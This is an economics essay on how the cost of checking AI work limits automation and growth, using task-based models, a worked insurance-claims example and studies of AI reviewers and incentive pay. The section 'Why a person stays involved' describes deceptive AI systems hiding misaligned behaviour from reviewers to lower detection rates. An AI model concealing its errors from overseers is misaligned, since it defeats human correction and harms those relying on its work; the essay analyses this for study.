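# How the Need to Supervise AI Limits Automation, and What That Does to Economic Growth

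## Tasks, supervision and growth: the ideas needed

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do many kinds of office, technical and research work. They also make mistakes, and some may pursue aims that their owners did not intend, so firms have people check what they produce. Checking takes time and money, so a system that looks cheap can be expensive once the cost of checking is included, and people keep doing some work that AI could do. Economists have long studied what happens to output when machines do part of the work and people do the rest, and their models can be used to study how much the need for supervision might reduce growth.

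### Production as a set of tasks

Most of these models build on one that the economist Joseph Zeira published in 1998. In Zeira's model, making a product requires a set of tasks. People can do all of them, and machines can do some. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, apply this model to AI, which they treat as the latest step in at least 200 years of automation, since the spinning jenny and the steam engine. In their version, each unit of a task takes one unit of labour if people do it, or one unit of capital once it is automated.

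Suppose a firm settles insurance claims. Each claim requires ten tasks: open the file, read the policy, collect documents, inspect the damage, estimate the repair, look for fraud, decide who is liable, write the decision letter, arrange payment, and answer the customer's questions. Each task takes a person one hour. With ten workers on a 40-hour week, the firm has 400 hours of work a week and settles 40 claims.

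Now AI takes over four tasks completely: reading the policy, collecting documents, writing the letter and arranging payment. The fraction of tasks that still need people, f, is 0.6. The automation share, 1 − f, is the fraction that machines do without human labour, here 0.4. Each claim now needs six hours of human work. If the firm keeps its ten workers and has enough customers, it can use their 400 hours a week to settle about 67 claims.

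Suppose instead that a person must check both the AI's reading of the policy and the letter it writes, and that each check takes half an hour. These are supervised tasks, which AI performs but which still take a fraction v of the human time they took before. Here v is 0.5. Because people still work on these two tasks, they belong to f, and the automation share is 0.2 rather than 0.4. Human time per claim rises from six hours to seven, and output is 57 claims a week. However cheap the software becomes, someone must still be paid for half an hour of work on each supervised task.

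A firm gives a task to a machine when the machine can do it at lower cost than a person. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) builds this rule into its model of the American economy. The cost of using AI includes oversight cost, which is the cost of the human time, delay and tools needed to check and correct the AI's work.

Automation does not always raise output, so Aghion and colleagues have to assume that the economy puts more capital into each automated task than labour into each remaining one. In the claims firm, software that could read only 30 policies a week would cut output from 40 claims to 30, however quickly the other nine tasks were done.

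The list of tasks can also change. Acemoglu and Restrepo, writing in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, stress that new tasks appear in which people have the advantage, and that these raise the demand for labour. Checking AI could be one such task. Jones and Tonetti keep the list fixed and point out that where every task is essential, a longer list can easily lower output. So a new duty to check AI may raise employment while lowering output. The fraction v accounts for the effect on output by counting the check as time that the old task still uses.

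### Complements and the elasticity of substitution

The claims firm's tasks are complements, because writing two letters cannot make up for a missing damage inspection. A car and its fuel are similar for a household that commutes by car. If fuel halves in price, the household drives somewhat more, but it cannot replace the car with fuel, and fuel takes up less of its budget. Tea and coffee are closer to substitutes. If coffee halves in price, many people drink less tea, and they may well spend more on coffee in total.

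The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures where a pair of goods or tasks lies on this scale. It is the percentage change in the ratio of the quantities buyers choose when the relative price changes by one per cent. When σ is 0, the proportions are fixed, as in the claims firm. When σ is below 1, the two are complements, and the one that becomes cheaper and more plentiful takes a shrinking share of spending. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and its share grows.

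When σ is below 1, a scarce task limits how much the other tasks can add to output. Economists call such a task a bottleneck or a weak link. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk that Jones and Tonetti gave in a Princeton webinar series, notes that software is about 2 per cent of the American economy, so an infinite amount of it would make the country about 2 per cent richer. That arithmetic holds for σ = 0.5, with all other inputs unchanged. The gain depends heavily on σ, and would be roughly 0.9 per cent at σ = 0.3 and about 8 per cent at σ = 0.8.

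The elasticity of substitution between tasks appears to be below 1, though estimates vary widely. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. They cite a meta-analysis by Gechert and colleagues that argues for a mean of 0.3, and individual studies with estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. All of these measure substitution between capital and labour, which Jones and Tonetti regard as an upper limit for substitution between tasks, because a firm facing higher wages can also change which tasks it automates. They also point to computing as a more direct clue. Computing power has grown enormously since 2000, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers and related equipment has fallen from about 4.3 to 3.0 per cent, as one would expect if computing complements other inputs. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, makes the same point about individual users, who have 100 million times more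 transistors than people had in the 1970s but have not become more productive by the same factor.

None of this evidence comes from an economy in which AI does a large part of the thinking. It supports treating tasks as complements, but it leaves σ uncertain in the range where the size of the effect is most sensitive to it.

### Baumol's cost disease

William Baumol described the consequences for a whole economy decades before modern AI. His *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967) divided economic activities into progressive ones, where output per hour rises year after year, and others where it rises only occasionally. Manufacturing was his example of the first kind, and a horn quintet was his example of the second. Five players need two and a half hours of labour between them to perform half an hour of music, and audiences would object to any attempt to reduce that labour.

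If factory pay rises with factory productivity, orchestras have to raise pay too or lose their players. Since the players produce no more music per hour than before, the cost of a concert rises without limit relative to the cost of an air conditioner. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. People may give up the expensive service, in which case it dwindles. But if they insist on having it in the same proportion to everything else, workers move into it from the progressive sector and growth slows.

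Baumol worked out how fast. Let productivity in the progressive sector grow at rate r, let it stand still in the other sector, and let K be the initial ratio of workers in the stagnant sector to workers in the progressive one. With the total workforce and the proportions of output fixed, the economy grows at

r / (1 + Ke^(rt))

after t years. With r at 3 per cent and the workforce split evenly at the start, growth begins at 1.5 per cent a year. After 50 years it is down to about 0.5 per cent, and it heads towards zero, although the progressive sector has never slowed down.

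Aghion and colleagues apply this lesson to AI, arguing that growth depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". They also show that automation can ease this constraint, because when a machine takes over a task that people did, the task moves from the stagnant group to the progressive one.

Whether checking AI is more like the concert or the air conditioner depends on what the check is for. If the law or the customer insists that a person look at the decision, the person's attention is the product, as with the quintet, and there is little to speed up. If the purpose is only to find errors, better tools may let one reviewer get through ten times as many files. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) report Korinek's conjecture that some human work would survive even full automation. His examples include childcare, sport, religious services and human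 oversight, with people as the final judges of the values that AI should serve.

### Level effects and growth effects

When the claims firm went from 40 claims a week to 67, its output made a one-time gain of 67 per cent. Economists call a one-time rise a level effect, and a lasting change in the growth rate a growth effect. If the firm took ten years to make the change, its output would grow by a little over 5 per cent a year for those ten years and then stop growing.

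A level effect can therefore look like a growth effect while it lasts. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, define explosive growth as a rise in world output of more than 30 per cent in a year, and observe that a large enough one-time gain would meet this definition if it came quickly. A tenfold rise in output requires growth of about 33 per cent a year if it takes eight years, but only about 6 per cent a year if it takes forty.

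In Zeira's model, automation permanently raises the growth rate. In Aghion and colleagues' version, long-run growth in output per person is g/(1 − α), where g is the growth rate of general technology and α reflects the share and importance of the automated tasks. If g is 1 per cent and α rises from one third to one half, growth rises from 1.5 to 2 per cent a year, because part of the extra output is invested in more machines and machines now do more of the work. The formula assumes σ = 1. It also implies that growth should have sped up throughout the twentieth century as automation spread. Growth did not speed up, so Aghion and colleagues reject the simple version.

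Steady growth can also come from a long series of level effects. If the claims firm shrank f by 2 per cent every year, its output would rise by about 2 per cent every year until it reached tasks it could not hand over. A requirement to check the AI's work delays a gain if it lasts five years, but could end the series if it is permanent.

### Why a person stays involved

People may remain involved in a task because the AI cannot do it, because the AI does it unreliably, or because the AI may deceive them. Most of the literature on bottlenecks is about the first case. The claims firm's software cannot climb onto a roof to look at storm damage, and, in Jones's example, computers invert matrices quickly but people still decide which matrix to invert. Checking the AI's work does not help with such tasks. Supervision matters only when the AI can do the task but its owner hesitates to rely on it.

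The error rate e is the chance that a piece of AI work is wrong, and the detection rate d is the chance that checking finds the error. If e is 5 per cent, 50 of every 1,000 letters the software writes are wrong, and a reviewer with a d of 90 per cent misses 5 of them. Erdil and Besiroglu give the example of language models that invent references. Such errors do more damage when tasks are complementary, meaning that one failed task spoils the value of the others. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the examples of a cook who follows most of a recipe and a programmer whose code partly works, and traces the idea to a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer. If each of the claims firm's ten tasks came out right 95 per cent of the time, independently of the rest, only about 60 per cent of claims would be free of error.

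Errors of this sort do not depend on whether anyone is checking, so the firm can check a random hundred letters, learn roughly how good the other nine hundred are, and check less as the record improves.

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its owner intends, and deceptive when it also hides its misaligned behaviour from the person checking. Hiding lowers the detection rate, d. If d falls from 90 to 50 per cent, 25 bad letters get through instead of 5, and the firm may not know that d has fallen, since an honest system and one that conceals its faults well can both show a clean record. Months of good results are then much weaker grounds for relaxing the checks. Erdil and Besiroglu discuss both unreliable and misaligned systems under the heading of alignment, without treating deception separately. In growth models generally, the two have a similar effect because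 both keep human time in the task. But practice and better records reduce the cost of supervising an unreliable system, and may do little to reduce it for a deceptive one.

### From oversight cost to growth

The argument that supervision limits growth has two steps. First, the cost of oversight determines which tasks are profitable to automate. Second, the share of tasks automated determines how far and how fast output can rise. Erdil and Besiroglu rely on the second step when they treat a need for supervision as equivalent to a cap on the share of tasks that AI can perform.

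Either link can fail. Firms automate what is privately profitable, meaning cheaper for the firm itself regardless of the harm to others. If customers or strangers bear the losses from undetected errors, a firm may automate without checking the work. Expensive oversight then does not hold down the automation share at all. The second link fails if σ is near or above 1, or if the tasks left to people are few and quick, because a low automation share then does little harm.

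Some historical evidence supports the second link. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if the set of automated tasks in American private business had stayed as it was in 1950, 87 per cent of the growth in total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital) up to 2023 would not have happened. The estimate assumes σ = 0.3 and uses a record of past automation that they compiled by querying ChatGPT, and they call their numbers preliminary. It also depends on what counts as automation. When a firm switches a task from a worker to a machine, the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing. The gain comes later, as the machine improves and the worker would not have. This is discouraging for supervised tasks, because the human part of the task does not improve with the machine.

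How much supervision suppresses growth depends on the comparison. Growth is suppressed in the weak sense if it is below what unconstrained AI would allow, and in the strong sense if it is below what it would be without AI. In Trammell and Korinek's account of unconstrained AI, growth rises dramatically once machines can do all the work of production, including building more machines, because labour no longer limits output. If an economy would grow at 2 per cent without AI and 10 per cent with unconstrained AI, but actually grows at 3 per cent, its growth is suppressed only in the weak sense, and it is still better off for having AI.

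The claims firm illustrates the difference between weak and strong suppression. It settles 57 claims a week, fewer than the 67 it could settle if nobody had to check but well above its original 40. If it had four supervised tasks that each took an hour and a half to check and repair, it would settle only 33, but a firm that knew this would go back to doing the work by hand. Weak suppression therefore requires only that checking takes time. Strong suppression also requires a reason for firms to adopt AI, or keep it, when total output would be higher without it.

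## Models of the firm: when supervised AI is cheaper than a worker

A firm can assign a task to a person, to AI with a person checking the result, or to AI without a check. The cheapest option depends on the cost of the work, the cost of the check, and the cost of any remaining errors. Only tasks done by AI without a check count toward the automation share.

### The break-even condition

Supervised AI is cheaper than a person if

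AI cost + checking cost + e·d·(cost of redoing) + e·(1 − d)·(loss from an undetected error) < human cost

This condition is a simplified illustration, and the published models add to it in several ways. As before, e is the error rate and d is the detection rate. We assume for now that people who do the task themselves make no errors and that reviewers never reject good work.

At the claims firm, a person takes an hour to write a decision letter, which costs $100. The AI writes one for $2, and a reviewer takes 18 minutes to check it, which costs $30. Redoing a bad letter costs $100, and a bad letter that reaches the customer costs $5,000. The table gives the average cost per letter.

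| Error rate and detection rate | Supervised AI | Unchecked AI | Person | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e = 5%, d = 90% | $61.50 | $252 | $100 | Supervised AI |
| e = 0.1%, d = 90% | $32.59 | $7 | $100 | Unchecked AI |
| e = 5%, d = 50% | $159.50 | $252 | $100 | Person |

If the AI gets 5 per cent of letters wrong and the reviewer is good, redoing faulty letters adds an average of $4.50 per letter and undetected errors add $25. The firm uses the AI and pays for the check. If the error rate is 0.1 per cent, the $30 check prevents only about $4.40 of expected loss per letter, so the firm drops the check and the letter counts toward the automation share.

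If the share of bad letters the reviewer catches falls to 50 per cent, as it might with a deceptive system, the firm keeps a person on the task, even though the AI makes no more errors than before. At this error rate, the reviewer has to catch at least 74 per cent of bad letters for supervised AI to be cheaper than a worker.

With a detection rate of 90 per cent, the firm supervises AI when the error rate is between about 0.7 and 11.5 per cent. With a detection rate of 50 per cent, that range shrinks to between 1.2 and 2.7 per cent. Poor detection therefore leaves more tasks with people, but it also leads the firm to use AI unchecked at higher error rates, because weak checks catch too few errors to justify their cost. Below a detection rate of about 31 per cent, supervision does not pay at any error rate.

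This assumes that the firm knows e and d. A firm that believes its reviewers catch 90 per cent of errors when they actually catch 50 per cent expects to pay $61.50 but pays $159.50, which is more than a person would cost. The condition also counts only the losses that the firm bears. If customers absorb $4,500 of every $5,000 loss, unchecked AI costs the firm $27 at an error rate of 5 per cent, against $39 with a check, so the firm skips the check and the bad letters go out.

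People make errors too. If a person gets 2 per cent of letters wrong, and each error loses the same $5,000, the human cost including errors is $200 per letter. Supervised AI is then cheaper even with the reviewer who misses half the errors, at about $162, which includes mistakes in the letters that people redo. With that reviewer, AI becomes cheaper once people get more than about 1.2 per cent of letters wrong.

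Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a reviewer who redoes the task after finding an AI error and may also get it wrong. Suppose the AI is right 65 per cent of the time and a person 75 per cent. If the reviewer finds half of the AI's errors, the two together get 78 per cent right, which is better than either alone. A firm that compares AI with a perfect worker will therefore leave people doing some tasks that supervised AI could do more profitably.

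### One check for several steps

The condition treats each task separately, but a look at the finished letter may also be enough to check the steps that led up to it. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model production as a fixed sequence of steps, all of them necessary. The firm can let AI run through several consecutive steps and have a person check only the last result. They call this a chain. If one attempt takes t units of the worker's time for prompting and checking, and the AI gets the steps right with probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, the chain takes on average

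t / (q₁ × q₂ × …)

because the worker tries again until the result is right.

A chain of AI steps can include some that a person would do faster if each step were handled separately. In an example from the paper, the first step takes 25 units of time whether a person does it or checks it, and the AI succeeds at it 95 per cent of the time. The second takes a person only 6 units, and the AI succeeds 30 per cent of the time. The third takes 8 units by hand or 4 to check, and the AI succeeds 90 per cent of the time. If the firm considers each step separately, it gives AI only the third, and the total is 35.4 units. If AI does all three with one check at the end, the total is 15.6, even though the worker needs about four attempts on average. If a person did the second step, the first would again need 25 units of human time, either to do it or to check it.

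The order of the work matters for the same reason. Demirer and colleagues describe a workflow with two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. When the good and bad steps alternate, the cheapest plan uses no AI and takes 28 units. When the two steps that AI does fairly well are next to each other, one check covers both and the total falls to about 24. Two firms with equally capable AI and the same list of tasks can therefore automate different shares of them.

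Only the last step in a chain takes human time, so every earlier step moves out of f and into the automation share. This matters for growth because longer chains can raise the automation share even if no single check becomes cheaper.

However, Demirer and colleagues assume that the final check catches every failure, and that checking a long chain takes no more time than checking its last step. They note that chaining keeps its advantage if checking time grows somewhat with the chain's length. A lower detection rate reduces that advantage more. Suppose the claims firm chains four $100 tasks, each with a 5 per cent error rate, so that about 18.5 per cent of finished claims contain a mistake. With four separate checks, at the prices above, a claim costs about $246. With a single check at the end, it costs about $198 if the check still catches 90 per cent of errors and the firm redoes all four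 tasks whenever it finds one. If the reviewer catches only 70 per cent, because a misread policy is hard to spot in a well-written letter, the cost rises to $368. The single check is cheaper than four separate ones only if it catches at least 84 per cent of errors.

In this model, when AI becomes more reliable at the steps in a stretch of work, the firm never takes back a step in that stretch that AI already performs. But the gains from better AI are uneven. In a two-step example, the firm uses no AI until a general index of AI quality reaches 0.5, then gives it only the easy step, and adds the hard step at about 0.92. Between those points, better AI only makes the easy step cheaper, with diminishing returns.

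### AI that checks AI

A second AI system might check a letter for $2, compared with $30 for a human reviewer. At a 5 per cent error rate, the AI check would be cheaper than human review if it caught more than about 79 per cent of errors, and cheaper than having a person write the letter if it caught more than about 63 per cent.

At $2 a check, the firm could run several checkers, but extra ones help only if they miss different errors. Two checkers that each catch 60 per cent of errors would together catch 84 per cent if their misses were independent. If they missed the same errors, adding the second would double the cost of checking and the pair would still catch only 60 per cent.

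There is good evidence that language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are substantially more correlated among more accurate models, and among models that share a developer or base architecture. So a firm that buys the two best systems on the market gets errors that are less independent than it might expect.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested whether reviews catch more errors when a second model does one of them. An Anthropic model produced 30 pieces of work, consisting of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Two reviews by the same model found 42.7 per cent of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different developer's model found 56.7 per cent. Two reviews by the strongest outside model did not find significantly fewer, so the gain may have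 come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A small, cheap outside model was no better than the original. The experiment has a single author, and the records of the same-model reviews contain no raw output, so the numbers need replication.

If AI reviewers caught the same proportions of errors in the claims letters and each review cost $2, the average letter would cost about $151 with two same-model reviews and $117 with the mixed pair. Having a person write the letter would still be cheaper than either.

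Cheaper AI checkers can make the same mistakes as expensive ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares ordinary language models with "decision models", which choose among permitted answers and write no explanation. The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much for the same scoring work and were often no more accurate. But where one decision model, Jev, was confident and wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent if the errors had been independent. They also simulated a cascade, in which the cheap judge settles the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to an expensive one. Even with ideal settings, the cascade beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, so it saves money but adds little to the detection rate.

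These judges scored essays, dialogues and answers, and a judgment counted as "wrong" if it differed from what human raters said. Rao and Callison-Burch acknowledge that the judges may agree partly because they are all harsher than the raters. Factual errors in a claims letter might show a different pattern.

AI can also help by picking out what a person should check. Suppose a $2 screening model flags a fifth of the letters, and the reviewer reads only those. Checking then costs an average of $8 per letter instead of $30. With a $5,000 loss at stake, screening is cheaper than reading everything only if the flagged fifth contains at least 90 per cent of the bad letters. With smaller losses, the screening model can miss more of them. Deception would make screening harder if the screening model had the same fault as the model it was checking.

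### Paying people to pay attention

The $30 is well spent only if the reviewer reads the letter, which the firm often cannot observe. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School have studied this problem. As the school's publication, Knowledge at Wharton, explains, reviewers of reliable AI spend their effort on work that is almost always correct, so firms have to pay them more and more to stay vigilant as the AI improves. Bastani and Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

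The firm could pay the reviewer a bonus for every letter that turns out to be right. With an error rate of 5 per cent, she would earn the bonus on 95 per cent of letters without reading any of them. Reading a letter raises her chance of earning its bonus by e·d, or 4.5 percentage points. If reading a letter takes effort she values at $30, the bonus has to be at least $667 for reading to be worthwhile. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, it has to be more than $33,000. A fine for missed errors would have to be just as large, and few reviewers could pay it.

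Yin, Su and Li (2026) show in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that no payment scheme based only on measured accuracy removes the problem. When pay rises in proportion to accuracy and workers are risk-neutral, the expected payment has to grow at least as fast as 1/e. More elaborate schemes, such as a bonus for a high score over many tasks or for agreement with other reviewers, also require a payment that grows without limit as e approaches zero. The lower limit they prove for these schemes grows only with the logarithm of 1/e, so an elaborate contract might be far cheaper than pay proportional to accuracy.

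Better AI can therefore reduce the range of tasks that a firm gives to AI. Suppose that reading a letter takes only $2 worth of effort, and everything else stays the same. At an error rate of 6 per cent, the firm has to pay a bonus of $37, and supervised AI costs about $74 a letter in total. If the AI improves and the error rate falls to 2.5 per cent, the bonus rises to $89 and the total to about $105. Unchecked AI would cost $127, so the firm goes back to having people write the letters. If the error rate falls further, to 1 per cent, the firm uses the AI unchecked, at $52 a letter.

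Firms may respond by limiting or delaying their use of AI, relying on it entirely and accepting some failures, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged, according to Knowledge at Wharton. In an earlier model, from *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020), a firm makes the last of these choices, investing less in AI reliability when it wants its employee to make an effort. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua) reports a field experiment with 181 professional recruiters, in which those who received better AI recommendations put in less effort and judged applications less accurately.

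Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, find that better AI can raise the premium firms pay to keep finance workers from shirking, because a project is more likely to succeed even when the worker does nothing. For the economy as a whole, such a premium is a transfer to workers and uses up no labour. It holds back output only when it leads firms to keep people on tasks that supervised AI could do with less labour.

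To get around the paradox, Yin and colleagues propose planting errors and paying reviewers a bonus for finding them. Suppose the claims firm plants an error in 5 per cent of letters and pays $667 for each one the reviewer finds. If the reviewer finds 90 per cent of them, the firm pays the bonus on 4.5 per cent of letters, an average of $30 a letter, however rare the AI's own errors are. The $30 in the break-even condition is therefore realistic for a firm that can plant convincing errors. Reviewers must not be able to tell planted errors from real ones, so Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the AI's past mistakes. Planting errors would work less well against deception, because a firm can plant only the kinds of error it already knows about.

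Supervision is also cheaper when the AI's errors are predictable. Suppose the error rate is still 5 per cent overall, but the firm can identify in advance the tenth of the letters that contain all the errors. Half of those letters are wrong, so a bonus of $67 is enough to get the reviewer to read them, and she can ignore the rest. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon describes knowing when to let AI take a task as a separate skill from reviewing or repairing its output.

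*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) tested bonuses that varied with the situation and reports that they improved the joint results of people and AI. However, people also found the work more demanding and completed fewer tasks.

### Workers who decide how much to check

In many workplaces the employee, not the firm, decides whether to use AI and how carefully to check it. Huang and colleagues model this choice. The worker weighs her effort against her own reward for success, while the employer usually has more at stake. Because the benefit of delegating is proportional to the amount delegated, she either does all the work herself or delegates all of it, with or without checking. A small improvement in the AI can therefore make her switch from delegating nothing to delegating everything.

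Under the model's default values, a success rather than a failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer. A person succeeds 75 per cent of the time and the AI 65 per cent. Suppose a worker cannot spot AI errors and spends 1 unit of effort doing the task by hand. Delegating would save her that effort but lose her 1.4 units through the lower success rate, so she does the work herself. If the AI improves to 70 per cent, she would lose only 0.7 units, so she delegates the task without checking the result. The AI's improvement therefore lowers the success rate from 75 to 70 per cent. The employer gains only once the AI reaches about 74 per cent.

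A worker who is good at spotting errors would have delegated the work to the same AI, checked its output, and succeeded more often. AI therefore makes the ability to check more important and speed at doing the work less important. Huang and colleagues find that when employers can observe checking effort, paying for it leads a wider range of workers to check.

Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, derive a similar result from workers' mistaken beliefs about the AI. In their model, a worker with limited time sets up each project, lets the AI attempt it, and then spends time t reviewing and correcting the result. If the AI fails with probability e, the project fails with probability e × exp(−t). More review makes each project less likely to fail but leaves time for fewer projects. As the AI improves, a worker who judges it correctly reviews each project less,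 takes on more projects, and completes at least as many successfully.

But if she overrates the AI, she can complete fewer projects with it than without it. Suppose setting up a project takes one unit of time and the AI gets 18 per cent of projects right. Working alone, she completes about 0.32 successful projects per unit of time. With the AI and a correct view of its accuracy, she completes 0.35. If she believes it gets half of them right, she stops reviewing and completes 0.18, little more than half what she completes alone. If she underrates the AI, she reviews too much, and her output still rises as the AI improves, but more slowly.

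Workers in this model stop reviewing very early because they lose only the reward when a project fails. A worker who lost $5,000 per failure would keep checking at much lower error rates. The model fits work where workers lose little from failure, but its finding about overconfidence applies more widely. Qi and Wang add that the firm pays for every use of the AI, so its profit falls even faster than output when overconfident workers rush through projects. They suggest charging workers for part of the AI's cost or correcting their beliefs about the AI. Correcting beliefs could reduce profit where workers underrate the AI, since the firm benefits from their extra care.

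A reviewer also has to stay good at the job. *The Institutional Window* (2026) describes what it calls a reliability paradox, in which people keep up their skills by working through the AI's failures and lose them when the AI handles the case. The share of cases that people must work through to keep their skill constant is

γ / (φe + γ)

where γ is the rate at which skill fades and φ is the rate at which working through failures builds it. As e falls, the share rises towards 100 per cent. For radiologists, the paper puts it at more than nine cases in ten.

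The result depends heavily on how quickly skill fades. If γ is a tenth of φ, people have to work through 67 per cent of cases at an error rate of 5 per cent, and 99 per cent at an error rate of 0.1 per cent. If γ is a thousandth of φ, the shares are 2 and 50 per cent. The formula assumes that reviewers learn nothing from checking correct work, but the share still rises as errors become rarer, provided they learn less from checking correct work than from dealing with a failure. If a firm must keep its reviewers able to do the work unaided, the hours they spend practising are part of the cost of oversight. With highly reliable AI, they could spend more time practising than checking.

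## Models of output: how much a given automation share can add

Firms' choices about individual tasks add up to an automation share for the whole economy. The extra output that a given share allows depends on how well plentiful machine work can substitute for scarce human work. Erdil and Besiroglu derive a short formula for this gain and use it to judge whether alignment problems could prevent explosive growth.

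### The formula

Their economy has a fixed stock of input, such as working hours, and divides it among many equally important tasks. If task i receives the input Iᵢ, total output is

Y = A × (average of Iᵢ^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

where A is general productivity. Economists call this a CES production function, short for constant elasticity of substitution. The exponent ρ is another way of writing σ, since ρ = (σ − 1)/σ. An elasticity of 1/2 corresponds to ρ = −1, and an elasticity of 1/3 to ρ = −2.

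The negative exponent makes tasks with little input into bottlenecks. With ρ = −1, the formula averages 1/Iᵢ and then inverts the result. A task with very little input has a large 1/Iᵢ and dominates the average, while a task with a very large input adds almost nothing to it.

Before automation, the economy does best by giving every task the same input I, and output is A × I. Machines then take over all but a fraction f of the tasks, and do them so cheaply that their input is practically infinite. Infinity raised to a negative power is zero, so the automated tasks drop out of the average. People move to the remaining tasks, each of which now gets I/f. Output becomes

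Y = A × [f × (I/f)^ρ]^(1/ρ) = A × I × f^((1−ρ)/ρ)

Output has therefore risen by a factor of f^((1−ρ)/ρ), which is the same as f^(−1/(1−σ)).

Suppose f is 10 per cent and σ is 1/2. Each remaining task gets ten times as much labour, so its 1/Iᵢ falls to a tenth, and only a tenth of the tasks still contribute to the average. The average therefore falls to a hundredth of its old value, so output rises 100-fold. If f is 25 per cent and σ is 1/3, each remaining task gets four times as much labour and output rises 8-fold. The table gives the factor for other values of f and σ.

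| Tasks that still need people (f) | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.7 | 4 | 10 |
| 25% | 4 | 7.2 | 16 | 102 |
| 10% | 10 | 27 | 100 | 2,150 |
| 5% | 20 | 72 | 400 | 21,700 |

The claims firm belongs in the column for σ = 0 because its tasks come in fixed proportions, and its output rises by a factor of 1/f. This is the strongest complementarity possible, so 1/f is the smallest gain as long as people can move from the automated tasks to the others.

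### Workers who cannot move

Much of the gain depends on people moving to the remaining tasks. The formula is the product of 1/f, which comes from that move, and (1/f)^(σ/(1−σ)), which comes from the abundance of whatever machines produce. When f is 25 per cent and σ is 1/3, the first factor is four and the second is two, so output rises 8-fold. If everyone who lost a task to AI stayed idle, output would rise only 2-fold.

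Jones and Tonetti use the smaller factor in some of their examples, which is one reason their gains look modest. Labour earns about two thirds of American GDP. They suppose that AI does the cognitive half of that work with infinite productivity and that nothing else changes. With σ at 0.3, GDP rises by 18 per cent. If the displaced workers joined the people doing the other half and were equally good at it, the gain would be about 48 per cent.

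The gap widens as f shrinks. In another of Jones and Tonetti's examples, people permanently keep 5 per cent of tasks, including running a kindergarten classroom and rewiring a renovated building. At σ = 0.3, infinite automation of everything else raises output about 3.6-fold if no workers move into the remaining tasks, and 72-fold if all of them can.

So the effect of supervision on output depends partly on who can supervise. A clerk who used to write decision letters can probably learn to check them, but may not be able to check a structural engineer's calculations. If retraining takes years, the gain starts near the smaller figure and rises slowly toward the larger one.

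### From a level to a growth rate

These factors describe one-time increases in the level of output, so the growth rate during the change depends on how long it takes. At 30 per cent a year, the threshold for explosive growth, output rises 8-fold in just under eight years and 100-fold in about seventeen and a half. If the same gains take longer, average growth is below the threshold. An 8-fold rise over twenty years is about 11 per cent a year, which would still be far faster than any rich country grows today.

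To grow at 30 per cent a year for a decade, an economy has to increase its output nearly 14-fold. With σ at 1/3, that requires f to fall below about 17 per cent. The limit rises to about 27 per cent with σ at 1/2, and to about 46 per cent with σ at 0.7. Whether an economy in which people keep a quarter of all tasks could grow this fast therefore depends on σ, an elasticity that nobody has measured for AI.

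### Why the gains come late

Growth is unlikely to be steady as automation spreads. Suppose that machines take over 1 per cent of the original tasks every year, and that σ is 1/2. Output grows by about 2 per cent in the first year, by 4 per cent a year when half the tasks remain, and by 8 per cent when a quarter remain. Growth passes 30 per cent only when people have fewer than 8 per cent of the tasks left. Growth speeds up because the tasks automated each year are a rising share of those that still limit output, and the freed workers are spread over fewer remaining tasks.

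Stronger complementarity delays the gains further. Erdil and Besiroglu suppose that full automation eventually raises output 100-fold and compare the paths of output for different elasticities of substitution (σ). In a simple version, each automated task gets 100 times its old input and people divide their labour among the rest. When half the tasks are automated, output has risen about 6-fold if σ is 2/3, but only 2.3-fold if σ is 1/6. At 90 per cent, the figures are about 68-fold and 16-fold. When σ is 1/6, automating the last tenth of tasks multiplies output by more than six.

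Jones concludes that growth accelerates only once the vast majority of weak links are gone. Slow growth early in automation is therefore weak evidence about how fast growth would be at the end.

Erdil and Besiroglu use the same pattern to answer people who expect automation to be too gradual for explosive growth. A 10,000-fold rise spread evenly over 80 years would stay below the threshold, but they think the transition would take 30 to 40 years at most, and that even a steady pace of automation would produce very fast growth as the last tasks were automated. This reply depends on all tasks eventually being automated. If people have to keep a quarter of them, the economy in the example above grows by about 8 per cent in its last year of automation and never reaches the years of fastest growth. In this model, supervision reduces growth especially sharply if the tasks that are hardest to check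 are also the ones that AI would otherwise take over last.

### The argument from alignment

Erdil and Besiroglu discuss several ways alignment problems could reduce the economic effect of AI. A system may perform impressively in the laboratory, but firms may not want to deploy it at scale if they cannot get it to reliably do what they want. Governments might also regulate it more strictly.

Some firms would deploy the system but keep people involved. Language models hallucinate, which means they state falsehoods as fact. If developers cannot eliminate this, work that demands strict accuracy may always need human involvement. Developers who worried about giving misaligned systems too much agency might also deliberately make them less independent than human workers. People would then make the important decisions, and their capacity to do so would limit output.

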